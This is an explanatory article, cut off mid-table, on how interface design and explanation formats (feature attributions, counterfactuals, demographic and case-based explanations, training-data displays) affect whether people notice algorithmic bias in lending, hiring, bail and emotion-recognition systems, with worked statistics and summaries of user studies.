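# How Interface Design and Explanation Format Affect Whether Users See Algorithmic Bias

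## What is a pattern of algorithmic bias, and why is it hard to see in single decisions?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats groups of people. Banks use algorithms to score loan applications, employers use them to sort job candidates, and some US courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In many cases a person still makes the final decision after seeing the system's advice on a screen. Designers can add the reasons for a recommendation, a chart of past results or a warning to that screen, partly to help the person notice and correct unfair treatment. In experiments, how well this works depends a good deal on the kind of unfairness.

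*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes an early case at a British medical school in the 1980s. The school had more applicants than places, so it built a program to sort them, using its past admission files as examples. The staff who had made those earlier decisions were apparently biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias. No one could have seen this bias from a single rejection, because the school had to turn away applicants of every background.

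### Bias, error and proxies

Unfair treatment counts as bias only when it is systematic. In the passage *What Is a Biased Computer System?* from their 1996 paper, Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine an automated credit advisor. If it regularly gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, it is biased, because a surname has no bearing on whether someone pays their bills. If a random glitch alters the credit record of one applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname, that applicant suffers an unfair decision, but the system is not biased, because the glitch could have hit anyone.

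A pattern of algorithmic bias is a difference in treatment between groups that persists across many decisions. Random errors, by contrast, do not consistently favor one group. A single unfair decision may be part of a pattern or a one-off, and the decision alone often does not show which. A pattern can also consist of decisions that each look reasonable.

The groups that matter most here are those the law protects. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race, religion or age, on which the law generally prohibits discrimination. Direct bias occurs when a system uses the protected attribute itself, as when a lending model takes gender as an input and lowers women's scores. Indirect bias occurs when a system uses a proxy, which is an unprotected feature that correlates with a protected one. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank whose system has no data on skin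 colour but finds that people from one postcode often default. If residents of that postcode mostly share a racial origin, refusing them loans harms that group. A women's college on an application can also be a proxy for gender.

Deleting the protected attribute therefore does not remove the bias. Deleting the proxies as well makes predictions less accurate, because many of them carry real information about the outcome. The postcode in the example does predict default, so a loan officer who reads one refusal from that postcode may find nothing wrong with it. The stated reason is true and relevant, and the harm is that it counts against some groups more than others.

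A pattern of bias is not automatically illegal. Under European law, indirect discrimination depends on the effect of a practice, regardless of intent, but an organisation can defend the practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Measuring a gap between groups is therefore only a first step in judging it.

### Measuring the gap

The commonest measure in hiring is the impact ratio. For each group, divide the number of favourable decisions by the number of people in the group, then compare that rate with the rate of the group that does best:

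$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{rate of favourable decisions for the group}}{\text{rate for the most favoured group}}$$

A value of 1 means equal rates, and lower values mean a larger gap. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires this calculation, by sex and by race or ethnicity, in audits of automated hiring tools (*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, 2023). *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than fifty other measures, many of which conflict with one another. Some assess whether a system treats similar individuals alike, rather than whether groups fare equally.

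The usual rule of thumb for deciding whether a group's selection rate is too low comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. In the codified text, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

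The rule's legal standing in the United States is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on unequal outcomes, the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional (*Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). The opinion does not itself have the force of law, according to *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Researchers still use the 80% threshold to flag gaps that deserve a closer look, including in the hiring dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues built.

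### Ten applicants

Suppose a user sees ten loan applicants, five men and five women, and the system recommends approval for three of the men and two of the women. The approval rate is 60% for men and 40% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, well below 0.8. The set-up comes from a lending experiment in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024). The researchers knew the model was biased because they had built the bias into it, but a user who saw only these ten cases could not know that.

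When five approvals are divided between two groups of five applicants, the most even split possible is 3–2. If gender played no part and the approvals were random, a 3–2 split in either direction would occur 79% of the time, and a split of 4–1 or more lopsided would occur 21% of the time. Only a 5–0 split would be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

The 80% rule doesn't help with batches this small. If a system gives every applicant a 50% chance of approval, the rate for one gender will still fall below four-fifths of the other's in about 74% of batches of five men and five women. Real bias also often stays hidden. If the true approval rates are 60% for men and 40% for women, women's approval rate will equal or exceed men's in about 37% of such batches.

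How many cases would be enough? The standard calculation needs two choices. One is the risk of a false alarm, set here at 5% with a two-sided test, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.96. The other is the chance of detecting a real difference, called the power of the test, set at 80%, which corresponds to 0.842. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two true rates and $\bar{p}$ for their average. The number of people needed in each group is

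$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.5, and the formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.707 + 0.842 \times 0.693)^2}{0.2^2} = \frac{(1.386 + 0.583)^2}{0.04} = \frac{3.877}{0.04} \approx 96.9$$

So the user needs about 97 men and 97 women, and even then would miss the difference one time in five. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number required. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, exactly on the four-fifths line, the user needs 388 people in each group.

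These figures also overstate how well a person could detect the bias. They hold only if someone tallies gender and outcome for every case without mistakes, and if the men and women are otherwise comparable. A loan officer who works through 194 files over several weeks keeps no such tally, and if the files list a college instead of a gender, there is nothing obvious to tally. Some tools guard against the opposite mistake, reading too much into a handful of cases. The dashboard by Verheyden and colleagues hides the scores of very small groups and shows a "not enough data" label instead.

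### What a screen can show

Users can also find a pattern without counting decisions, because an explanation may show the mechanism that produces it. The explanation could be for a single decision, such as the system's refusal of one of the three women.

A feature attribution shows how much each input pushed the decision about the applicant one way or the other. Goyal and colleagues used a simple statistical model that gives each input a weight. For a numerical input such as the loan amount, they multiplied the applicant's value by the weight; for a category such as employment status, they used the weight of her category. They showed the results as bars, blue towards repaying on time and red towards paying late. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as a smaller loan. A display of similar cases shows her application beside those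 of similar applicants, with their outcomes. A group summary reports rates for men and women rather than her individual case, perhaps as an impact ratio. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer.

Local explanations cover one decision, and global explanations cover how the system behaves across many decisions. The bars for this applicant are local. A group summary is global, and so is the model's full list of weights, since the same weights apply to everyone. Counterfactuals, similar cases and reasoning traces are usually local.

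A local explanation can sometimes reveal bias in a single case. A red bar labeled "gender: female" shows that gender counted against this applicant, though not how many women the model refuses in total. If the bar is labeled with the name of a college instead, the user has to know that the college admits mainly women and make the connection to gender. A group summary shows the size of the gap between groups but not its cause, and it requires someone to have recorded or estimated which group each person belongs to.

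### Who is looking

People's roles also affect what they can see. Decision-makers such as loan officers and recruiters usually see cases one at a time, each with a recommendation attached. They may handle enough cases for a pattern to emerge, but an ordinary case screen doesn't show combined results.

The people affected by the decisions see much less. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a customer whose bank refuses a loan on its website learns neither the reason nor whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women. Some people never learn that there was a decision. If a system shows a job advertisement only to men, the women it excludes don't know that they have anything to complain about.

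Auditors are in the best position to see a pattern, if they get the records. With thousands of decisions and each person's group membership, they can calculate impact ratios and test whether the differences could be due to chance, though they may know little about how staff use the recommendations day to day. Everyday users of search engines, translation tools and chatbots see only the few outputs they ask for. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how Google Translate turned a gender-neutral Turkish sentence about a doctor into "He is a doctor" and one about a nurse into "She is a nurse". Either translation is acceptable by itself. A user would have to try many occupations to find out that the tool tends to choose "he" for some jobs and "she" for others.

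### From display to fairer decisions

Even if the right information reaches the right person, four things have to happen before anyone is better off, and experiments measure them in different ways.

1. The bias is shown. The display contains enough for a careful reader to detect the pattern.
2. The user notices it. Researchers may ask which group the system disadvantages, or whether the system is fair.
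3. The user relies on the system differently. Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the system's advice, and over-reliance is following it when it is wrong.
4. The resulting decisions are fairer. Researchers compare the rates for each group after the human has decided, for example with an impact ratio.

Many studies use fairness perception, meaning how fair a person says the system is, as a sign that the user has noticed bias. This sign is imperfect because a low rating can reflect general distrust and a high one can come from a reassuring chart. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Rader and colleagues in which people rated a system as less fair after learning only that it used AI, not how it worked. Fairness ratings also don't measure how fairly users then make their own decisions.

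Each step can fail for a different reason. A user may not recognise the proxy in a display. A user who does recognise it may believe that the gap reflects real differences in repayment, or may not know which recommendations to reject. In the ten-applicant example, an impact ratio of 0.67 does not identify which of the three refused women, if any, should have had a loan. Time pressure and the wish to avoid blame also push people to "rubber stamp" the computer's recommendations, which psychologists call automation bias.

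Relying less on the system does not guarantee fairer decisions either. A user who distrusts it might overrule two of its ten recommendations. If the user refuses one more man and one more woman, the approval rates become 40% for men and 20% for women, and the impact ratio drops from 0.67 to 0.50. If the user instead approves one more of each, the rates become 80% and 60%, and the ratio rises to 0.75, even if the user never noticed a pattern. If the user approves one more woman and refuses one more man, the original gap reverses, and the men's approval rate is 0.67 times the women's. The user relies on the system equally in all three cases, but the fairness of the outcome differs. In real decisions, Goyal and colleagues found that people shown explanations recognised a direct gender bias more often but also approved fewer women.

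## Do people notice bias in the training data or results they are shown?

The simplest way to make a system transparent is to show people the examples it learns from, called training data, or the results it produces. Often a person has labelled each example, such as by marking a photograph of a smile "happy". A company can show users some of these examples, describe who labelled them, or list recent results. None of this explains how the system reaches a decision, so users have to work out for themselves whether it treats some groups unfairly. When researchers at Penn State and Oregon State University tested whether people could do this from training data, most people saw no problem.

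### Happy white faces, sad Black faces

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, used 12 versions of a mock system that supposedly read emotions from photographs of faces. Real systems of this kind tend to perform poorly for people of some races and skin colours, as Khan and Stinson (2025) note in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*.

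The mock training data had one of two faults. In some versions, race was correlated with emotion. For example, every happy face was white and every sad face was Black. A system trained on these pictures can classify them all correctly by skin colour alone, so it may then classify a smiling Black person as sad. In other versions, every face, happy or sad, was white. A system trained without Black faces is likely to make more mistakes on them.

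A count of faces by race exposes only the missing group. Suppose the training data consists of 100 faces, half of them happy and half sad:

| Training data | Happy, white | Happy, Black | Sad, white | Sad, Black | Share of Black faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and emotion go together | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Black faces missing | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Race and emotion unrelated | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

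Black faces make up 50% of the total whether race predicts emotion perfectly or not at all. To tell the two cases apart, a viewer has to check the race of the happy faces and then of the sad ones.

The study included three online experiments with 769 participants. The first used data in which race and emotion were correlated, and the second used data with one group missing. The third added versions with the races swapped, which made five conditions: happy white and sad Black faces, happy Black and sad white faces, all white faces, all Black faces, and a set with no correlation between race and emotion. Most participants in the first two experiments were white, but the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white people for the third.

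Researchers asked participants in three experiments whether the AI system treated every racial group equally. Most participants in all three reported no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. Sundar told the university that people missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face".

### Why errors stand out

Participants mostly began to notice bias when the system made more mistakes on Black faces than on white ones. In an earlier experiment, four examples were enough to raise ratings of bias. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed some of their 430 participants how a mock system had classified two white and two Black faces. The biased version got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong, while the unbiased version got all four right. Participants then rated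 statements such as "The Emotion Reader AI was racially biased" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. The average was 4.07 for the biased version and 1.70 for the unbiased one.

Four faces are weak evidence of racial bias. If a racially unbiased system made mistakes on two of them, both would be Black faces one time in six. Some caution was therefore reasonable, and the average participant was unsure rather than convinced, with a rating of 4.07, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale.

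Another step of the same experiment may partly explain why two errors raise more suspicion than a whole set of skewed photographs. Before seeing any results, participants looked at a sample of labelled training faces. Half the participants saw correct labels and the other half saw wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of the labels at 6.10 and 1.77 respectively, so they had clearly looked at the pictures. But a wrong label, such as "sad" on a smiling face, can be spotted in a single picture. When all the happy faces in a set are white, every picture can still be labelled correctly, and the fault exists only across the set. The viewer must also predict what a system would learn from the set, whereas biased results show the unequal treatment directly.

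People are less likely to notice bias in a model's results when they can't tell which results are wrong. Most people can see whether a face is smiling, but few can tell from a profile whether a law graduate will pass the bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts failure for every Black man and a pass for everyone else. Participants read eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions. Of the 28 who saw little else, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written comments. Nobody in the whole study worked out the full rule. The profiles also listed grades and class rank, which gave participants other plausible reasons for each predicted failure.

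### Who noticed

In the third experiment by Chen, Jang and Sundar, Black participants were more likely than white participants to say that the system was biased, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. It seems more likely that they recognised a negative portrayal of their own group than that they were better at spotting a correlation. If they were better at that, they should also have objected to the reverse data set, with happy Black faces and sad white ones, which would teach a system an equally false rule.

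Personal experience may also affect whether people notice bias. Chen became interested in the subject after AI systems failed to recognise her face and speech accurately, which she thinks was probably because she is an Asian woman. She told her university that she often realises a system is biased only after a bad experience with it (Elon University, *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*).

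The size of the racial difference is uncertain because the groups were small. The 769 participants were spread over 12 versions, about 64 per version on average, and the third experiment divided its participants further by race. Still, a company that tests a display of training data on a mostly white group may get few complaints about data that Black users would object to.

### How a reassuring display raises trust

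Companies can also display training data to reassure people. Chen and Sundar (2024), in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, tested such displays on 597 people. Chen describes a design that varied whether the screen showed racial diversity in the training data, whether it showed racial diversity among the labellers, whether the results were biased, and whether the system invited feedback. Either sign of diversity was associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust.

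The researchers attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing by how well it matches their picture of a type. Diverse data matches most people's picture of a fair system, but it is weak evidence of fairness. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) varied the racial make-up of an emotion-recognition model's training data in a simulation. It found that balance had some influence on performance for each race but could not fix other problems, such as bias among the people who label the pictures. A screen could also truthfully state that the data has equal numbers of Black and white faces when all the sad faces are Black.

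The labelling experiment suggests that a reassuring display can partly outweigh bad results. Chen and Sundar measured three kinds of trust on seven-point scales: cognitive trust (belief that the system is competent and reliable), affective trust (an emotional bond with it) and behavioural trust (stated willingness to act on its output). Among people who saw no results, cognitive trust rose from 3.37 for those who found the training data least credible to 5.62 for those who found it most credible. Among those who saw biased results, it rose only from 3.53 to 3.66, so on this measure the evidence of bias cancelled the reassurance.

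Behavioural trust, or willingness to use the system, followed a different pattern. Accurate labels made the data seem more credible, which raised willingness by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points even after people had seen biased results. The researchers suggest that some participants may have dismissed two wrong answers as a one-off, or given the training data more weight because the results depend on it. Average willingness across the experiment was only 3.06, below the midpoint, so accurate labels seem to have reduced reluctance more than they created enthusiasm.

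Accurate labels did not show whether the system worked equally well for Black and white faces. Correll and colleagues tested how correct information that doesn't help people judge fairness affects their decisions. One group saw the bar-exam model's accuracy, charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar past candidates. The model's 93.7% accuracy looked impressive, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate. The group shown this information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Its over-reliance was also higher, at 89.3% compared with 75.3%, and fewer of its members mentioned problems with race or gender than in the group that saw the least information.

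Asking users for feedback did little to counter misplaced trust. Chen told Elon University that in the diversity experiment, the request did not significantly change people's willingness to use the system when the results were biased. When the results were unbiased, the request made people less willing to use the system, especially white participants, who took it as a sign that the system was less useful. Some of the same researchers have also tried coaching people as they write prompts for an AI system.

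### Did people miss the pattern, or see it and not call it bias?

Sundar's explanation is that people missed the link between race and emotion and often trust AI to be neutral. That may be right, but participants could have had other reasons for answering that the system treats every group equally. One might have noticed the white happy faces and assumed that the sample did not represent a much larger collection. Another might not have known that a system can learn skin colour by accident. A third might have understood the risk but reserved judgement because they had seen no unfair result. This last person would not be making a mistake, since the question was about how the system treats people.

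Researchers can't separate these possibilities with a fairness rating alone. They could first ask people to describe who appears in each category, then to predict which new faces the system will get wrong, and only then to judge its fairness. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions with racial identities, similarly distinguishes between noticing a racial difference, expecting it, finding it stereotypical and wanting it.

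An earlier result also suggests that people do not always assume neutrality. Chen and Sundar cite their own 2021 poster, in which participants could not tell racially balanced data from unbalanced data and suspected both of being equally biased.

People seem to notice bias more easily when the display does the counting for them. For *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) adapted the "datasheets" that Gebru and colleagues had proposed for developers into documentation of training data for ordinary users. Questions and answers covered how the data was collected, its known problems and its recommended uses, and bar charts showed the demographics of the people in it. The 27 participants gave systems with flawed data a median fairness score of 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28, against 22.5 for systems with fairly balanced data. In interviews, 12 participants said the demographic information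 gave them a clear picture of potential biases. The fairness dashboard by Verheyden and colleagues gives similar counts for a system's results.

The difference in scores is weaker evidence than it seems. The flawed data was always for systems that made bail decisions or read facial expressions, while the balanced data was for systems that handled university admissions or recognised speakers. People might rate a bail algorithm as less fair whatever its data looked like. The flawed versions also had small samples and mentioned earlier problems with the data, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone noticed a demographic imbalance. Five of the 27 also said that just having the documentation made them trust the systems more.

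Anik and Bunt (2024), in *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, asked 39 people to critique an automated hiring system using either a story about its training data or a set of questions and answers. The format affected what people criticised and how accurate their criticisms were.

### From a mock system to real use

The mock systems make bias easier to see than it usually is. Real training data rarely has only white faces in one category and only Black faces in another, and people who miss a complete racial separation will probably miss a partial one. The researchers also mentioned racial groups in their question, a cue that users of an ordinary interface would not get.

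Other features of the experiments may have made people less attentive than they would be in real life. Participants in the labelling study earned $1.50 for about ten minutes and had nothing at stake. People whose own faces a system has misread have more reason to look closely, though they would seldom see how it treats anyone else. People's answers about whether they would be willing to use a system also don't establish what they would do. Correll and colleagues recorded decisions, but the cases were hypothetical and had no consequences for the candidates.

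Survey evidence is consistent with bias being hard to notice in practice. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 89% of respondents knew that AI can be biased, but only 41% could confirm that they had encountered such bias themselves, and 37% were unsure.

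## Which explanations of a single decision expose bias?

Training data and past results leave users to work out for themselves how a system decides. An explanation attached to a decision gives them part of the answer, and its format determines which part. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, reviewed technical and legal proposals for explaining automated decisions and sorted them into four styles:

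- Input influence is a feature attribution, which lists how much each factor counted.
- A demographic explanation gives the outcomes of people in the same groups, such as the same age or gender.
- A sensitivity explanation is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would reverse the decision.
- A case-based explanation presents a similar case from the past.

### One defendant, four explanations

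Suppose a court's system predicts that a 27-year-old Black man will reoffend within two years. He faces a misdemeanour charge and has two previous convictions. The system adds up points and predicts reoffending if the total is above zero. Everyone starts at −0.40. He gets 0.45 for being under 30, 0.15 for each conviction, −0.40 because the charge is not a felony, and 0.177 for being Black:

$$-0.40 + 0.45 + 0.30 - 0.40 + 0.177 = 0.127$$

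Only the 0.177 comes from a real model. The other numbers are fictional, and so are these four texts that a judge might read:

| Style | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Age under 30: +0.45. Two previous convictions: +0.30. Race, Black: +0.18. Misdemeanour charge: −0.40. |
| Demographic | In our records, 52% of Black defendants, 39% of white defendants and 57% of defendants under 30 reoffended within two years. |
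| Sensitivity | The prediction would have been "will not reoffend" if the defendant had been 30 or older, had had one previous conviction, or had been white. |
| Case-based | A similar past defendant was a 26-year-old Black man with two previous convictions and a misdemeanour charge. He reoffended after 14 months. |

The sensitivity text is the hardest to misread because the judge can see, without doing any arithmetic, that a white man with the same record would have received the opposite prediction.

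The input-influence text also shows that race counted against the defendant. Without the points for race, the total would be −0.05 and the prediction would reverse. A judge might still conclude that race hardly mattered, because it has the smallest number on the list.

The demographic text doesn't show whether the system uses race. Its percentages describe past defendants, so two systems built from the same records would produce the same text even if only one of them used race. One judge might read the gap between 52% and 39% as a good reason for the prediction, and another as a sign that police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), a study of 85 people, similarly found that judgements of fairness depended on how people interpreted differences between groups.

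The case-based text reveals the least. Both men are Black, so the judge can't tell whether race made a difference. A white man with the same record would be a more useful comparison. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) created such profiles for a parole experiment by giving each criminal history to a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They did this to remove bias from the test cases, but a case-based explanation could use the same method.

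Whether an explanation exposes bias also depends on whether it shows what happened to a similar person or what the system predicted for them. In the bar-exam experiment by Correll and colleagues, the model predicted failure for every Black man. The researchers deliberately displayed the real exam results of similar past candidates instead of the model's predictions for them. Only some of the Black men had failed, so the results, though accurate, hid the model's rule.

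If the system relied on a proxy such as postcode instead of race, the input-influence and sensitivity explanations would not mention race. The demographic and case-based explanations would still mention it, but they would not show that postcode was a proxy for race.

### Which style do people find fair?

Binns and colleagues wanted to know how people affected by a decision would react to each style. They first interviewed 19 people about fictional decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. All the decisions went against the person concerned.

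Several participants liked sensitivity explanations because the person could act on them, for example by asking for a smaller loan. Demographic explanations offered no such help, and one participant complained that a statistic about women's frozen accounts gave "no information you can do anything with". The objection to case-based explanations was that one employee's poor performance is no evidence about another's.

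Two online experiments followed. In the larger one, each of 325 people saw 12 cases with a single style of explanation, or none, and the style made little difference to their ratings. In the smaller one, 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. Here the style did affect ratings, and participants rated case-based explanations lowest, most consistently in comparison with sensitivity explanations. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style repeatedly stop paying attention to it and concentrate on the details of the case.

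These experiments measured only how fair people thought the decisions were. The decisions didn't come from a real model, so there was no known bias to find and no rating was right or wrong. Preferring explanations that give useful advice is also different from being able to detect bias. An applicant who learns that a smaller loan would have been approved can ask for one. Learning that a white applicant would have been approved could reveal bias, but the applicant can't use it to get the loan.

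### A model with a known bias

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) used a model whose bias they could measure. It predicted reoffending from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled the records to investigate COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool used by US courts. The researchers trained one version of the model on the raw data and another on data they had processed to reduce racial bias.

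The two versions differed in the weight, or coefficient, that they gave to race. It was 0.177 in the raw version and −0.036 in the debiased one. In this type of model, called a logistic regression, the total converts to a probability $p$ as follows:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{total}$$

A coefficient of 0.177 therefore multiplies a person's estimated odds of reoffending by $e^{0.177} \approx 1.19$. The model gave a Black defendant odds about 19% higher than those of an otherwise identical white defendant. The debiased version gave the Black defendant odds about 4% lower.

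The researchers also found 23 cases in which changing only the defendant's race changed the prediction. This let them test for two kinds of unfairness. They compared the raw and debiased versions of the model to test for overall bias, which affected every Black defendant a little, and compared the 23 cases with the rest to test for unfairness in particular cases.

More than 160 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged how fair the model's predictions were. A program generated explanations from the model in four styles: two global (input influence and demographic) and two local (sensitivity and case-based).

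Sensitivity explanations worked best for exposing unfairness in particular cases, probably because they showed explicitly when a different race would have changed the prediction. A global explanation can't single out those cases because it describes the model the same way to everyone.

In principle, a global list of weights has an advantage in exposing bias in the whole model, because it shows the weight on race to every user, including those who never see one of the 23 cases. Dodge and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of unfairness may need different styles of explanation. But they also found that global explanations could make people more confident that the model was fair.

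Participants considered case-based explanations less fair than the others, as in the earlier study. This is not evidence that they had detected bias, because a style that makes every model look unfair does not help anyone pick out the biased one.

### Why a sensitivity explanation can miss race

A sensitivity explanation mentions race only if race alone would reverse the prediction. Write $s$ for a person's total from everything except race. A white defendant's total is $s$, and a Black defendant's is $s + 0.177$. Their predictions differ only if one total is above zero and the other is not:

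$$-0.177 < s \le 0$$

This covers Black defendants whose estimated risk is between 50% and 54.4%, and white defendants whose estimated risk is between 45.6% and 50%. Outside these narrow ranges, the model still adds the same points for race, but they don't change the prediction.

If the man in the example had four previous convictions instead of two, his total would be 0.427, a risk of 60.5%. For a white man with the same record, the total would be 0.25 and the risk 56.2%. Both risks are above 50%, so the sensitivity text would mention his age and his convictions but not his race. The screen could truthfully state that changing his race would not have changed the prediction. A judge could take this to mean that the system does not use race. The difference in risk could still harm him if the judge sees the percentage as well as the prediction.

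A stronger bias is easier to notice. If the coefficient were 1.0, the explanation would mention race for every Black defendant with an estimated risk between 50% and 73%. When the bias is weak, whether a user sees it may depend on chance. If 5% of cases fall in the narrower range, someone who reads ten explanations has a 40% chance of seeing at least one that mentions race. Researchers can select such cases in advance, but a judge sees whichever defendants come to court.

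Designers also decide which changes the explanation may mention. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked people to play a hiring manager and choose between pairs of candidates. Each profile had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. When a man competed with a woman, the supposed AI assistant always recommended the same gender, men for some participants and women for others. About half of the participants also saw explanations that named a qualification in which the rejected candidate had scored lower and stated that a higher score would have changed the recommendation.

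For those pairs the explanations were false, because the assistant ignored the scores and chose by gender. They were also plausible, since the rejected candidate had scored lower on something. Only 8 of the 294 participants, including those who saw explanations and those who didn't, reported any systematic bias. The question was open-ended and optional, so others may have noticed the bias without reporting it. But 51 people tried to work out the assistant's rule, suggesting patterns such as a preference for education or for the candidate on the left.

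A designer might leave race and gender out of a sensitivity explanation because applicants want to know what they can change, and they can't change those. This makes the advice more useful but bias harder to detect. One remedy would be to write two separate texts, one listing useful changes and the other always reporting how the score would change if only race or gender were different. Reporting the score would also reveal bias in cases like that of the man with four convictions, whose prediction stays the same.

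### Why a global explanation can reassure

A list of weights can make a biased model look sensible. A judge would expect most of the factors in the example, such as previous convictions, and these carry more points than race. The list is also the same for every defendant, which may look like equal treatment. People who feel they understand a model may trust it more, whether or not they have noticed what is wrong with it.

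Other global information can have the same effect even if it doesn't describe how the model works. Correll and colleagues showed one group only the bar-exam model's predictions and a little background, and that group rated the model's fairness towards different races at 3.9 out of 7 on average. A group that also saw accuracy statistics gave an average rating of 4.8, although the model used race in the same way in both conditions. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and their ratings of gender bias and of the model's overall ethics did not differ significantly, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

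A statement that experts have checked a system for fairness tells the user even less about a particular decision. Yet *Who Made That Decision and Why?* found that such certifications, as well as sensitivity and case-based explanations, could narrow the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human decisions. The two earlier studies compared explanation styles with one another, whereas this one tested whether explanations make AI seem as fair as a person, so its result for case-based explanations does not necessarily conflict with theirs. For detecting bias, a higher fairness rating is an improvement only if the system is fair enough to warrant it.

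### Newer displays

Most current explanation tools use charts instead of the short texts of 2018 and 2019. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues compared six displays of biased models in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2026). Several of the displays, including those made with the popular tools LIME and SHAP, are input influence explanations. Ceteris-paribus profiles are closer to sensitivity explanations, because they plot how the prediction changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. Anchors give a rule that is enough to settle the prediction, such as "four or more previous convictions", and that rule can leave out race even when race adds to the score.

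The displays that people understood better made them trust the models less, largely because they saw more of the bias. Extra information had raised trust in the bar-exam model without helping people judge fairness. The amount of information in a display therefore seems to matter less than how much it explains about the use of race or gender.

An explanation can also show bias directly. Daish and colleagues put a chart next to the AI's parole advice that showed how much each factor contributed to ethnic bias, so users don't have to infer unfairness from a list of weights. However, the bias values shown to the 48 participants were simulated with a random number generator, and the experiment tested their decisions, not whether this chart exposes bias better than the four older styles. A real system would also need a reliable measure of its own bias to produce the chart.

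### People judge the same explanation differently

Two people can read "Race, Black: +0.18" correctly and still disagree about whether the prediction is fair, since one may object to any use of race and the other may accept it if it makes predictions more accurate. Dodge and colleagues found that people's criteria for judging fairness and their earlier views about algorithmic fairness, including whether a model should use race as an input, affected how they reacted to the different explanation styles. Someone who cares mainly about which inputs a model uses will look for race on the list, while someone who cares about accuracy may want to know how often the model is right.

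A person who sees the points for race and approves of them will therefore give a high fairness rating, just like a person who overlooked them.

The direction of the bias also matters. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) told 1,193 people in plain words how an algorithm for hiring or bail treated different groups, so participants didn't have to detect bias themselves. Participants of every political leaning, race and gender condemned algorithms that favoured historically privileged groups and approved of those that treated everyone equally.

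Participants disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these algorithms as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated them as badly as discrimination. In bail decisions, racial minorities approved of them and the racial majority did not. Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had been systematically unjust did not change their opinion of these algorithms.

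If an explanation shows extra points against Black defendants, most users who notice them will probably disapprove. If it showed points in their favour instead, users could all fully understand the explanation and still give it very different fairness ratings.

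## Do explanations work when the model uses a stand-in for gender or race?

When an explanation lists points for race, a judge can object to them. But US lenders are not allowed to consider gender or race in loan decisions, so their models usually leave both out. Bias can still enter through a proxy for gender or race, and an explanation can then describe the model correctly without showing either one.

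### How an accurate chart can leave out gender

In a logistic regression, a feature attribution comes straight from the sum that the model calculates. Take an invented lending model and a woman who asks for a fairly large loan:

| Input | How the model gets the number | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | The same for every applicant | +0.20 |
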